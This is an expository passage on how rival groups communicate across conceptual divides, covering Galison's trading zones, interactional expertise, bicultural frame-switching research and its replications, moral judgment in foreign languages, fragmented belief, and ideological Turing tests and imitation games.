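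In *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from the book, Galison explains that he took his solution from anthropologists who study trade between cultures. Some peasants in south-western Colombia believed that if a godparent hid a banknote in his hand during a baptism, the priest baptised the note instead of the child. The owner later spent the note, quietly calling it by name, and expected it to come back with other notes from the same pocket. The shopkeeper who took it in exchange for eggs saw it as ordinary money, but the two could still trade because they had to agree only on the exchange.

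Galison calls a setting where groups coordinate in this way a trading zone. In physics, theorists trade predictions for experimenters' results. A theorist may be convinced that a particle exists because its existence follows from principles she regards as central, while an experimenter sees it as one more hypothesis to test. They can still discuss how the particle would decay and agree on what to look for.

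Galison's hardest case for Kuhn is the word "mass". Kuhn thought that physicists could measure Newton's mass and Einstein's in the same way only at low speeds. But in the early 1900s experimenters used very fast electrons to compare rival theories of mass. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, though only Lorentz thought that the electron flattened as it moved. Einstein started from clocks and rulers and made no assumptions about the electron's structure. Yet all three theories implied how hard it would be to deflect a fast electron sideways. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it would be about 1.8 times as hard as for a slow electron under Abraham's theory, and about 2.3 times as hard under Lorentz's and Einstein's.

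When Kaufmann's measurements seemed to count against him, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly but accepted that it was relevant. The theorists could therefore test their claims without agreeing on what mass was. But the experiments could not decide between Lorentz and Einstein, because their theories made the same numerical prediction for different reasons.

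### From jargon to pidgin to creole

Galison borrowed his names for contact languages from linguistics. A jargon is a handful of terms for a particular job. A pidgin combines elements of at least two languages, but nobody speaks it as a first language. It typically has a small vocabulary, few word endings, a fixed word order and no subordinate clauses. A pidgin becomes a creole when it grows enough for children to learn it as their native language. By then its speakers have restored much of the complexity that the pidgin lacked, and they can use it for poetry or for talking about language itself.

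The Motu of what is now Papua New Guinea used a simplified form of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. Newcomers learned this form, and the colonial police, many of whom were not native speakers, extended it for their work. It became known as Police Motu, and people eventually used it in radio programmes and everyday life.

Galison's example from physics is a two-volume textbook that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote in the 1960s. The first volume, which they intended partly for experimenters, gives rules for drawing diagrams of particle collisions and calculating how likely each collision is. It leaves out most of the theory that justifies the rules. For example, it assumes that no two electrons can occupy the same state, which the second volume proves. The symbol ψ describes a single particle in the first volume, but in the second it stands for a field that can create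 and destroy particles at every point. Readers of either volume can still calculate how light scatters from an electron and get the same answer.

Galison regards the first volume as an attempt to create a stable pidgin. In *Trading with the Enemy*, he denies that such a language is an inferior version of the full theory, since some of its calculations are more elaborate than the theorists' proofs. Many pidgins never become creoles. After 1945, for example, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped that "neutronics" would flourish as a joint field, but it more or less disappeared.

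### Physicists and engineers build radar

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in late 1940 to develop radar from a British device that produced microwaves. Radio engineers normally designed circuits with simple algebra, using voltages, currents and resistances. This method failed for microwaves because their wavelength is about the size of an ordinary component, so the energy radiates away. Engineers had to send the waves through hollow metal pipes instead. Theoretical physicists could describe the waves with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but solving them for every new design took too long.

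Julian Schwinger, a theorist at the laboratory, began by deriving practical rules from Maxwell's equations. As he absorbed the engineers' habits, he turned to their technique of equivalent circuits. Engineers had long treated a loudspeaker as if it were made entirely of electrical components, which let them ignore its moving parts. Schwinger's group treated pipes and cavities the same way.

A thin metal obstacle inside a pipe shows how this works. The field close to the obstacle is complicated, but an engineer mainly wants to know how much power gets past. A physicist can work out the field once and summarise its effect as a number *b*, the strength of an imaginary component connected across the circuit. If the obstacle absorbs no power and nothing else in the pipe reflects the wave, then:

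share of power reflected = *b*² / (4 + *b*²)

When *b* is 2, half the power comes back. The engineer can use this number without knowing how the physicist found it.

Galison argues that the physicists and engineers made a new jargon from parts of both their languages, and that the physicists were not translating their theory for the engineers. The theorists had only just calculated these quantities and the engineers had only just built the components, so neither group had old terms for the other to translate. They also couldn't simply carry over "voltage" and "current" from ordinary wires. After the war, students could learn microwave electronics without belonging to either field theory or traditional radio engineering, and Galison concludes that the pidgin had become a creole.

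The physicists changed too. After the war Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. He could not calculate what happened at arbitrarily high energies, just as he had been unable to calculate the whole field near an obstacle. He again used a few parameters to represent the details he did not need, a procedure called renormalization. Schwinger later said that his radar work had led him to this approach. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan and arrived at a similar theory, also thought his wartime work had been important. Their agreement makes the influence more credible, although both accounts are retrospective. Schwinger had adopted an engineer's way of solving problems while remaining a theoretical physicist.

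### Learning the language without the work

People can also cross a boundary by learning another group's language without doing its work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the British sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. Managers of technical projects rely on interactional expertise, as do coaches who have never played their sport.

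Collins noticed the ability in himself in the late 1990s, after several years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect the waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish thought a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the physicists could keep noise low enough. An instrument a hundred times as long would be a hundred times as sensitive if its noise was no worse.

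Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a configuration that the large instruments needed to get enough light. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. Barish agreed it might, but he considered such noise a hard technical problem rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found a reasonable next step in a physicists' argument without being a physicist, and Barish was there to correct him. He had taken his general case from a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, so the exchange doesn't show how far he could have gone alone. He later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test that excluded mathematics.

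Collins and Evans also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which states that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become fluent enough to match them on any test that uses language alone. They present this as a bold conjecture and now think it needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development. If it is even roughly right, long conversation can replace much of the participation that MacIntyre expected of a learner. But Collins and Evans suspect that she would still need regular contact with practitioners to keep her command of their language from decaying.

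### Four kinds of trading zone

In 2007 Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman classified trading zones by how much coercion brings the groups together and how far their cultures merge. Their *Trading zones revisited* (2017) restates and extends the scheme.

| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly voluntary | Inter-language: chemists and biologists create biochemistry | Fractionated: physicists learn how astronomers talk and think |
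| Mostly coerced | Subversive: a dominant group's language displaces the other's | Enforced: galley slaves pull on poles and may not know that they are moving a ship |

Galison's pidgins and creoles belong in the inter-language cell. In a fractionated zone, the groups may share only an object that each uses for its own purposes, or one group may learn the other's language, though not every member has to. LIGO's physicists wanted astronomers to point telescopes towards the source of any possible signal, so they sent some members to spend time with them as "ambassadors". In December 2016 the physicists were advised by email that the astronomers "would prefer we send out more triggers than less" (triggers are alerts about possible signals). The ambassador's job is to predict how the other group will react to a new proposal, which is part of what fluency requires.

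A collaboration can also move between the cells. Once LIGO had detected gravitational waves, its physicists and the astronomers began to merge into one community. Wartime radar is hard to place, because the threat of defeat pushed physicists and engineers together but they still needed each other's knowledge. Galison suggests that the physicists, who had more prestige, supplied most of the terms and the engineers supplied the methods of calculation. Some linguists have found a similar division between dominant and subordinate groups in pidgins.

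### How much of Kuhn's claim survives

Galison says that laboratories are about "the coordination between action and belief, not about translation". He agrees with Kuhn that the groups do not translate each other's theories, but he denies that this cuts them off from each other. The electron experiments are strong evidence against the claim that scientists with different concepts of mass must talk past each other. They are weaker evidence against Kuhn's later position, which allows evidence to work in the ordinary way wherever two lexicons match. Lorentz and Einstein, for example, could both accept a measurement of how far an electron's path had bent. Many of Galison's trading partners also needed each other, whereas Copernicans wanted to replace Ptolemy's astronomy.

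Collins (2016), in *The Notion of Incommensurability*, argues that cooperation across a conceptual divide does not remove the divide. When he and the philosopher Martin Kusch wrote a book about action, they spent months using "action" in different ways without realising it. They knew only that they could not sort out the foundations of the book. Once they noticed the difference, they could translate between the two meanings, so this was not incommensurability in Kuhn's strict sense, but Collins says it had the same effect until then. He thinks the boundaries of a group's language remain the boundaries of its knowledge, whether or not outsiders can cross them.

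Collins adds that he has never come across a pidgin or creole in his own practice or fieldwork. Galison describes interactional expertise as command of a pidgin-like way of speaking, which physicists also use when they talk informally without mathematics. Part of this dispute is about what counts as a language, since Galison includes diagrams, circuits and computer code. His description fits the argument between Collins and Barish in that it involved no calculation. But Collins could hardly have seen where Barish's case was open to challenge if he had known only a few agreed terms and rules.

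### What a pidgin leaves out

A pidgin leaves out many of the reasons that connect one claim with others, and this often does no harm. Around 1990 two groups tried to count the curves of a certain kind in a particular geometric space. Mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 with a computer program. String theorists, who study a proposed theory of matter, got 317,206,375 by a method the mathematicians could not understand. Comparing this one number was enough to expose an error in the mathematicians' program, and the corrected result matched the physicists'. But afterwards both sides wanted to understand the other's methods, and they began to write papers together and train students in both fields.

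People can also share a method for years while disagreeing about why it works. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos developed the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to simulate processes too complex to calculate directly. For example, to simulate dye spreading along a thin tube, a computer can repeatedly toss a simulated coin for each molecule, moving it one step right for heads or left for tails. After four tosses, a molecule has a 6/16 chance of being back where it started and a 1/16 chance of being four steps to the right. With enough molecules and small enough steps, the results approximate the solution of the diffusion equation.

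In *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, Galison contrasts two views of this agreement. On one view, the equation describes reality and the coin tosses approximate it. The chemist Gilbert King thought the reverse, because he believed nature was random and the equation was an abstraction. People on both sides could run the same program and check it for the same errors.

The missing reasons matter more when a case arises that nobody planned for. In the radar example, *b* depends on the frequency of the wave, so an engineer who changes the frequency has to ask the physicist for a new number or learn how to calculate it. Collins and colleagues had a similar problem with a software firm they hired to write a program for their experiments. They expected the firm to adapt its work as it came to understand what they needed, but it did only what they had specified in advance and charged extra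 for changes. They eventually hired their own programmer, who became part of the research team. Groups can therefore work together without knowing each other's reasons if they can specify beforehand what each must deliver, but otherwise somebody has to understand both sides.

People with conflicting values can also reach limited agreements of this kind. Galison describes Boyd Fuller's study of negotiations over water in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests had irreconcilable values. Some of their early meetings "exploded", but they later negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water without giving up those values. Galison says nobody yet understands systematically why some such attempts succeed and others fail.

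Ana and Ben might likewise agree that the dam must release enough water each spring to keep the side channels wet. Ana could accept the rule because her surveys find young fish there, and Ben because the older fishermen remember what happened when the channels dried out. The rule would work for both of them in an ordinary year. In a drought, with too little water for every channel, they would have to choose which to save, and neither could tell from the rule what the other would choose.

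## How bicultural people hold two frameworks

An immigrant's daughter may learn one set of expectations at home and another at school, and use both all her life. Psychologists call people who have absorbed two cultures bicultural. Some researchers think bicultural people interpret the same event differently depending on which culture they have just been reminded of, an effect called frame switching. If so, a bicultural person has something like the ability of Kuhn's bilingual, who keeps two vocabularies apart, but picked it up in ordinary life.

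### The fish in front

The best-known test of frame switching uses a picture of fish. In 1994 Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found that American students tended to explain a cartoon fish's movements by something about the fish itself, while students in China tended to point to its surroundings, such as the other fish. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, note that the two groups did not differ when the moving objects were a circle and a rectangle, so the difference seems to concern social events.

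Americans and Chinese people live under different institutions, so comparing them can't show that culture causes the differences between them. Ying-yi Hong and colleagues instead studied students who had absorbed both cultures in Hong Kong, which Britain had ruled for more than 150 years. They showed one group eight pictures associated with America, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty. A second group saw Chinese images, such as the Great Wall and a dragon, and a third saw neutral ones, such as clouds. Everyone then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of the others and rated explanations on a 12-point scale. A high score meant confidence in an internal explanation, such as that the fish was leading the rest.

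The averages in this experiment, which Hong's group published in 1997, were 7.22 after the American pictures, 6.74 after the neutral ones and 6.28 after the Chinese ones (as reported in Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025, *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*). In another experiment, students explained the picture in their own words. Internal explanations made up 84% of the answers after American pictures, 72% after neutral ones and 52% after Chinese ones.

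Hong, Morris, Chi-yue Chiu and Verónica Benet-Martínez set out a general theory in *Multicultural Minds* (2000), with evidence from Hong Kong students and Chinese Americans. They proposed that a person can hold two conflicting systems of cultural knowledge because the two do not guide her interpretation at the same time. A cue such as a flag makes one of them easier to bring to mind. According to Wang and colleagues, a test in the 2000 article had 75 participants and found an effect about twice as large as in the 1997 experiment.

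Knowledge that comes to mind affects an explanation only if it applies to the case. In a 2003 follow-up, Hong and colleagues found that the pictures changed people's explanations only if the lone fish was a different colour from the others. Participants apparently had to see an individual and a group before their ideas about individuals and groups affected their explanations.

### When the cue backfires

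When reminded of one of their cultures, some bicultural people respond in the style of the other. *Negotiating Biculturalism* (Benet-Martínez, Leu and colleagues, 2002) attributes this to differences in bicultural identity integration, the degree to which a person sees her two cultures as compatible. In three studies, Chinese Americans who saw their cultures as compatible gave more external explanations after Chinese images and more internal ones after American images. Those who saw them as opposed showed the reverse pattern.

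Research on priming, in which a cue influences a later judgment, suggests two reasons for this. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales report that people may react against a cue if they are aware of it or find it unpleasant. A Chinese American who feels torn between her cultures may be quicker to notice a dragon or a flag, and may take it as pressure to choose a side.

This matters for rival frameworks because the people who hold them usually do see them as opposed. If Ben starts talking about what the old fishermen remember, Ana might insist more firmly on her fish counts, even if she understands him well. It would look as if her views had hardened, but the studies measured a momentary reaction, not a lasting change of belief.

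### How well the priming results have held up

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales tried to reproduce the original effect in six experiments in Hong Kong with a total of 2,671 participants. They preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They began with the original cultural pictures and later used updated ones. They also tested people over thirty, changed the colour of the fish, and used materials only in English or only in Chinese. None of the experiments produced the predicted effect. In the second, the students who had seen Chinese pictures were significantly more confident in internal explanations, the opposite of the prediction.

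In the same year, Wang and colleagues reported large effects among students in both Hong Kong and mainland China. The table gives the difference between the American and Chinese picture groups in standard deviations. A positive number means internal explanations were stronger after American pictures, as the theory predicts.

| Study | Participants, including the neutral group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
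| Original Hong Kong experiment, 1997 | Students | 0.38 |
| Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, six experiments pooled | 2,671 Hong Kong residents | −0.04 |
| Wang and colleagues, Hong Kong | 107 students | 1.48 |
| Wang and colleagues, mainland China | 272 students | 1.06 |
| Wang and colleagues, mainland China | 258 adults born before 1978 | 0.27, not statistically significant |

Wang and colleagues included older adults, who grew up before China opened to foreign trade and travel, as a comparison. If the pictures changed explanations merely because of how they looked, they should have affected this group too. The researchers admit that older people may just be less sensitive to priming.

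The six null results deserve more weight. Wang and colleagues did not preregister their studies, and their effect in Hong Kong is almost four times the original, which is unusual for a replication. They also asked participants who saw cultural pictures to name the country each picture symbolised, which may have drawn attention to the study's purpose.

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the most likely reason for their own results is that Hong Kong has changed. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% to 8.1%. But this explanation does not fit the large effect that Wang and colleagues found in the same city. People over thirty also showed no effect, though many of them had grown up in or near the colonial period. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales suggest that people may need to continue living between two cultures to keep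 both frames available. They consider it unlikely that the original finding was a false positive, because later studies agreed with it. But a false positive seems more plausible than they allow, since several of those studies measured something other than explanations of behaviour.

Opposite reactions could also cancel out in an average. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found no evidence that people with stronger Chinese or Western selves responded differently. But this test concerned the strength of the two identities, not their compatibility, so some people may still have followed the cue while others resisted it.

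A related priming effect, reported by Wendi Gardner and colleagues in 1999, has also failed to replicate. Wu (2021) tested 468 people in Shenzhen and found no effect detectably different from zero. So there is no good evidence that a few pictures reliably switch people from one cultural frame to the other. Bicultural people may still have a second frame and switch to it when a conversation requires it, which a slide show does not test.

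### Language as the cue

A more natural cue is the language a person is speaking. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (2004), Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett asked people which two of three things belonged together, such as a monkey, a panda and a banana. Pairing the two animals groups them by category, while pairing the monkey with the banana groups them by relationship. Bilinguals from mainland China and Taiwan grouped by relationship more often when tested in Chinese than in English. Those from Hong Kong and Singapore, who had usually learned English earlier, answered much the same way in both. In either language, the Chinese participants grouped by relationship more often than European Americans did.

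Cues can also interfere with language. According to Language Magazine, research by Morris and Shu Zhang found that frame switching can disrupt people's performance in their second language because it happens automatically. This suggests that Kuhn's bilingual may not always control which vocabulary she uses.

The language of a question may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to culture. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) asked people to imagine standing on a footbridge as a small train approaches five people on the track. They could save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the train, which would kill him. In the first experiment, with 317 participants from four countries, 20% said they would push him when asked in their native language and 33% when asked in a foreign one.

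Perhaps one of the languages carried norms that favoured the common good. To test this, Costa and colleagues gave the dilemma to 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, each of whom had learned the other language. The percentages are of people who would push the man:

| Native language | Asked in Spanish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| English | 40% | 18% |

English raised the number of Spanish speakers willing to sacrifice one man to save five and lowered the number of English speakers willing to do so, so the cause was using a foreign language, not the culture associated with it. In a second dilemma, people could save the five by pulling a switch that diverts the train towards one man, and about 80% chose to do so in either language. This is also evidence against the idea that people answer at random in a foreign language, which would have pulled the figure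 towards 50%.

Costa and colleagues argued that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern of choices but disputed the explanation. In their study, a foreign language dulled emotion in both dilemmas but changed judgments in only one, and the dulled emotion did not account for the change. They proposed instead that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language.

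Later work suggests that the effect is smaller than it first appeared. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 participants and found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas like the footbridge, but no reliable effect for dilemmas like the switch. By the usual conversion, an effect of that size would raise the share of people willing to push the man from 20% to about 31%. A meta-analysis described in *Beyond Trolleyology* also found an effect only where the action involves direct contact with the victim, but estimated it at below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found no effect on moral decisions in two preregistered studies. In the first, however, people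 using a foreign language took longer, felt less sure of their answers and changed them more often.

Fluency may reduce the effect. In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, using a foreign language raised the share willing to push by 32 percentage points among less proficient speakers and by 20 among more proficient ones. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022) found a similar relationship in their meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same*, though other meta-analyses have not. If the relationship is real and extends to frameworks, beginners may judge less emotionally within a rival framework than the people who live by it. For example, a scientist who has just learned to reason like a vaccine sceptic can reproduce the sceptic's inference from a sick child to a dangerous vaccine without feeling the alarm that makes it compelling.

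### Habits of explanation and rival claims

Even if frame switching were reliable, it would be only a partial model for learning a rival theory. A cultural frame mostly affects what people notice and which explanation occurs to them first. A fish may swim in front both because it is bold and because the others are driving it forward. The original scale treated these explanations as opposites, but Wang and colleagues point out that some people may accept both, so a student who gives a different one each day need not be contradicting herself. But an astronomer who says that Mars circles the Earth and later says that it circles the Sun has contradicted herself, unless one of those times she was only reporting what other people think.

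Cultures also include claims. Azande say that witches exist, and the Irish and English speakers in MacIntyre's example disagreed about who owned the land around Derry. But the experiments on frame switching did not cover such claims. They also measured shifts in average answers, not whether a Hong Kong student could explain an event in a way that Americans would accept as their own.

The age when a person meets the second culture may matter too. Wang and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martin and Shao in which people raised in two cultures from early childhood gave the same kind of explanation whichever images they saw, while people who had met their second culture later switched depending on the images. Martin and Shao suggested that an early mixture produces one blended way of thinking. If so, an adult who learns a rival framework may find it easier to keep the two apart than someone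 with MacIntyre's two first languages, though the original results from Hong Kong suggest the opposite.

### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have a separate account of how one person can rely on claims that contradict each other. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so all three could not be true.

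Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained a belief about the direction of the street, another contained a belief about the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Since no fragment contained all three beliefs, he never drew the absurd conclusions that follow from a contradiction. When he put the fragments together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest, a belief that neither fragment had contained.

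In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that a description of a person's state of mind must list the information she has and also say for which purposes she can use it. For example, someone who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" may agree at once that "dreamt" is one. Likewise, a person who has learned a rival framework may be able to use it in conversation with people who hold it but fail to think of it when she makes a decision alone.

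A historian can explain Ptolemy without having fragmented beliefs, since she can consistently report his views and reject them. Evans-Pritchard is a more likely case of fragmented beliefs, because he reasoned in terms of witchcraft while among the Azande but rejected it in his book. Holding fragmented beliefs differs from interpretive drift, in which a person's way of interpreting events slowly changes.

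Andy Egan argues in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that a mind divided into fragments can be better than a unified one, even for a thinker with unlimited processing power. People form some beliefs in unreliable ways, and division stops a mistake in one fragment from spreading to the rest. Someone who spends a year among people whose claims she cannot check might pick up false beliefs there without relying on them at home.

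Fragmented beliefs cause problems when two fragments bear on the same decision. Suppose that at her desk Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam will ruin the fishery, but on the river with Ben's family she thinks the chance is 60%. A ticket that pays £100 if the fishery is ruined is then worth £10 to her at her desk and £60 on the river. She would gladly sell the ticket for £20 at her desk and buy it back for £50 on the river, losing £30 whether or not the fishery is ruined.

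Fragmentation also prevents comparison. MacIntyre's bilingual can find that a rival tradition solves a problem in her own only if she applies both to that problem. Doing so may change her mind, as it changed Lewis's. Until Ana does this, her answer will depend on where somebody asks her. A researcher who questioned her on the riverbank might conclude that she had converted, while one who phoned her office a week later might conclude that her views had not changed.

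## How fluency is tested: the ideological Turing test and the Imitation Game

People who say they understand their opponents usually offer no other evidence that they do. The American economist Paul Krugman told an interviewer that liberals like himself could explain what conservatives think, because they listened to them, but that conservatives could not explain what liberals think. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, quoted this claim in a 2011 Econlib post and proposed a way to test it.

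Caplan adapted the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his ideological Turing test, someone who rejects a view takes the machine's place and tries to pass as someone who holds it. Caplan proposed joining five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. Voters who could not tell the six apart would still pick the impostor one time in six by chance, so even a perfect imitator would fool only about 83% of them.

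Caplan was confident because economics students at leading universities have to learn the arguments liberals rely on, such as those about market failure, but can earn a doctorate without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He thought a fair test should compare people in the same field, and academics with other academics rather than with entertainers. One of his readers predicted that minorities would have an advantage because they hear the majority's views all the time. The reader, an American Jew, expected to pass as a Christian far more easily than any Christian friend could pass as Jewish.

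Caplan also thought the results would be evidence about who is right. He argued that a position is less likely to be true if someone who can explain it correctly still rejects it. But if a fluent liberal rejects libertarianism and a fluent libertarian rejects liberalism, this rule counts against both positions. It helps decide between them only if fluent people reject one much more often than the other. Even then, the people who made the effort to learn a view may have differed from everyone else before they started.

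The first attempts were informal. A reader commenting on a second Econlib (2011) post pointed out that the writers had signed their imitations, so everyone knew their real opinions and could not judge fairly. Leah Libresco, a blogger who was then an atheist, avoided this problem by making entries anonymous when she ran the test later that year. Atheists and Christians each answered questions twice, once sincerely and once as a member of the other group, and readers voted on the entries. Libresco could therefore see how often readers disbelieved sincere answers, which is needed to tell whether a pretender who convinces 60% of readers has done well.

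### A judge who asks questions

Turing based his own test on a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman while a judge questions him and a real woman in writing. Collins and Evans went back to this game to measure interactional expertise. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules. The judge and one player belong to the group in question, and the other player, the pretender, does not. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and sees both players' answers. The organisers ask judges to consider how well each player understands the group, not who seems to be lying.

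At the end, the judge says which player is the pretender or admits to not knowing. The results of many games give an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

The ratio is the number of right judgements minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of judgements, including those where the judge did not know. It is 1 if judges always catch the pretender and 0 if they do no better than chance. Collins and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get what they call the pass rate. In one set of games in Granada, for example, women judged men who were pretending to be women. They were right 59 times, wrong 7 times and undecided 15 times, so the ratio was 52/81, or 0.64, and the pass rate was 36%.

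The early experiments compared groups that differ in how much they hear each other talk. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about red and green, while people with normal colour vision rarely hear the colour-blind discuss what they see. If fluency comes from conversation, colour-blind people should be better at passing as people with normal colour vision than the other way round. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reported results that fit this prediction. Judges could not distinguish people who had absorbed a group's language from its full members, but they could pick out people who had not.

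Collins and Evans then tried blindness as a harder case. They expected to find a point at which conversation alone was no longer enough, but to their surprise they did not. Blind people pretending to be sighted passed 86% of the time, compared with 13% for sighted people pretending to be blind.

In such comparisons, some judges ask harder questions than others, and a pretender may pass because the genuine player happened to give a poor answer. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) tried to remove both problems. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once imitating the other group. Judges then read one description at a time and decided whether it was genuine. This made the scores easier to compare, but judges could no longer ask their own questions. The results again suggested that people pick up a group's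 unspoken knowledge by spending time with its members.

Pass rates depend a good deal on the questions. In Granada, men pretending to be women passed 68% of the time when individual women wrote the questions, but only 36% of the time when groups of four women discussed the questions first. The rate was 41% when the researchers repeated the group version six months later. Women pretending to be men also did worse against questions from groups, passing 57% of the time instead of 84%. Collins and colleagues think the groups pooled what they knew and dropped questions that reflected one person's unusual experience. Neither 68% nor 36% is therefore the definitive measure of how well men in Granada understand women.

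Two groups can also get similar scores by knowing different things. Straight men pretending to be gay had a pass rate of 65% in Cardiff and 58% in the Polish city of Wrocław, a difference that could be chance. In Wrocław, 59% of the judges' questions were about the players' own lives, many of them about coming out. In Cardiff only 32% were, and judges asked more about preferences and specialist knowledge. Straight men in Cardiff might have done much better or much worse with the Polish questions.

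### Collins and the gravitational-wave physicists

Collins tested his own fluency in the same way. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions, none of them mathematical, to Collins and another physicist in the field. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, reports that nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist. By the formula above, his pass rate was 122%. A rate over 100% means the judges found the pretender more convincing than the genuine member, but nine judges are too few to establish that Collins was more convincing than the physicist.

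Collins spent less time with the physicists after the mid-2000s, and in 2015 he took a second test to see how much he had forgotten. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how he and several others answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum score of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from social scientists |
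|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Physicists in the field scored Collins close to their colleagues and well above astronomers who had been attending seminars on gravitational waves for years. Social scientists with no special knowledge of the subject gave everybody much the same score, so passing with them as judges would have meant very little.

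Collins also marked the answers himself, and found that his own knowledge was out of date. On a question about why physicists might build a detector underground, he was sure that the physicists had answered wrongly. He remembered that the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air above the detector. This had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the Earth's surface were the more serious problem. A learner can therefore be fluent in an old version of a framework without realising that its holders have changed it.

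### Three British controversies

Caplan's proposal left open how to score people who only write arguments and never meet a judge. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) developed a scoring method in *The Ideological Turing Test* and tried it on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of each controversy. Every participant wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give.

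Another 1,200 people then rated these arguments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each argument. To score an imitation, the researchers looked at the ratings it received from people who really held the view. They used two pass marks:

- **Absolute:** the rating is 6 or 7, meaning "agree" or "strongly agree".
- **Relative:** the rating is at least as high as the average that people gave to genuine arguments for their own side, rounded to a whole number.

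| Writers and the side they imitated | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans imitating non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans imitating vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Leavers imitating Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers imitating Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
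| Vaccine opponents imitating supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters imitating opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |

These pass rates are for arguments rather than people. Brand and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding was high, but admit that others could see the figures as a surprising failure. On Brexit and veganism, the average ratings of imitations were at most about a quarter of a point below those of genuine arguments. On vaccines, the gap was between half and three-quarters of a point. This fits Wee's view that the two sides of the vaccine debate differ about evidence itself, though other explanations are possible.

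Veganism shows why the baseline matters. By the absolute mark, non-vegans seem to understand vegans far better than vegans understand them. That gap may reflect how lukewarm non-vegans were about arguments for their own side. They rated arguments against veganism at 4.49 on average, slightly lower than the 4.55 they gave to arguments for it, perhaps because many people who eat meat have never needed to justify it. A vegan could reproduce their reasons exactly and still not get them to agree.

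The relative mark corrects for this. For arguments against veganism it was 4, which meant "neither agree nor disagree", and vegans reached it 71% of the time. For arguments in favour of veganism it was 6, the same as the absolute mark, so the non-vegans' score stayed at 71%. However, the relative mark also allows vegans to pass with arguments that their audience neither agrees nor disagrees with.

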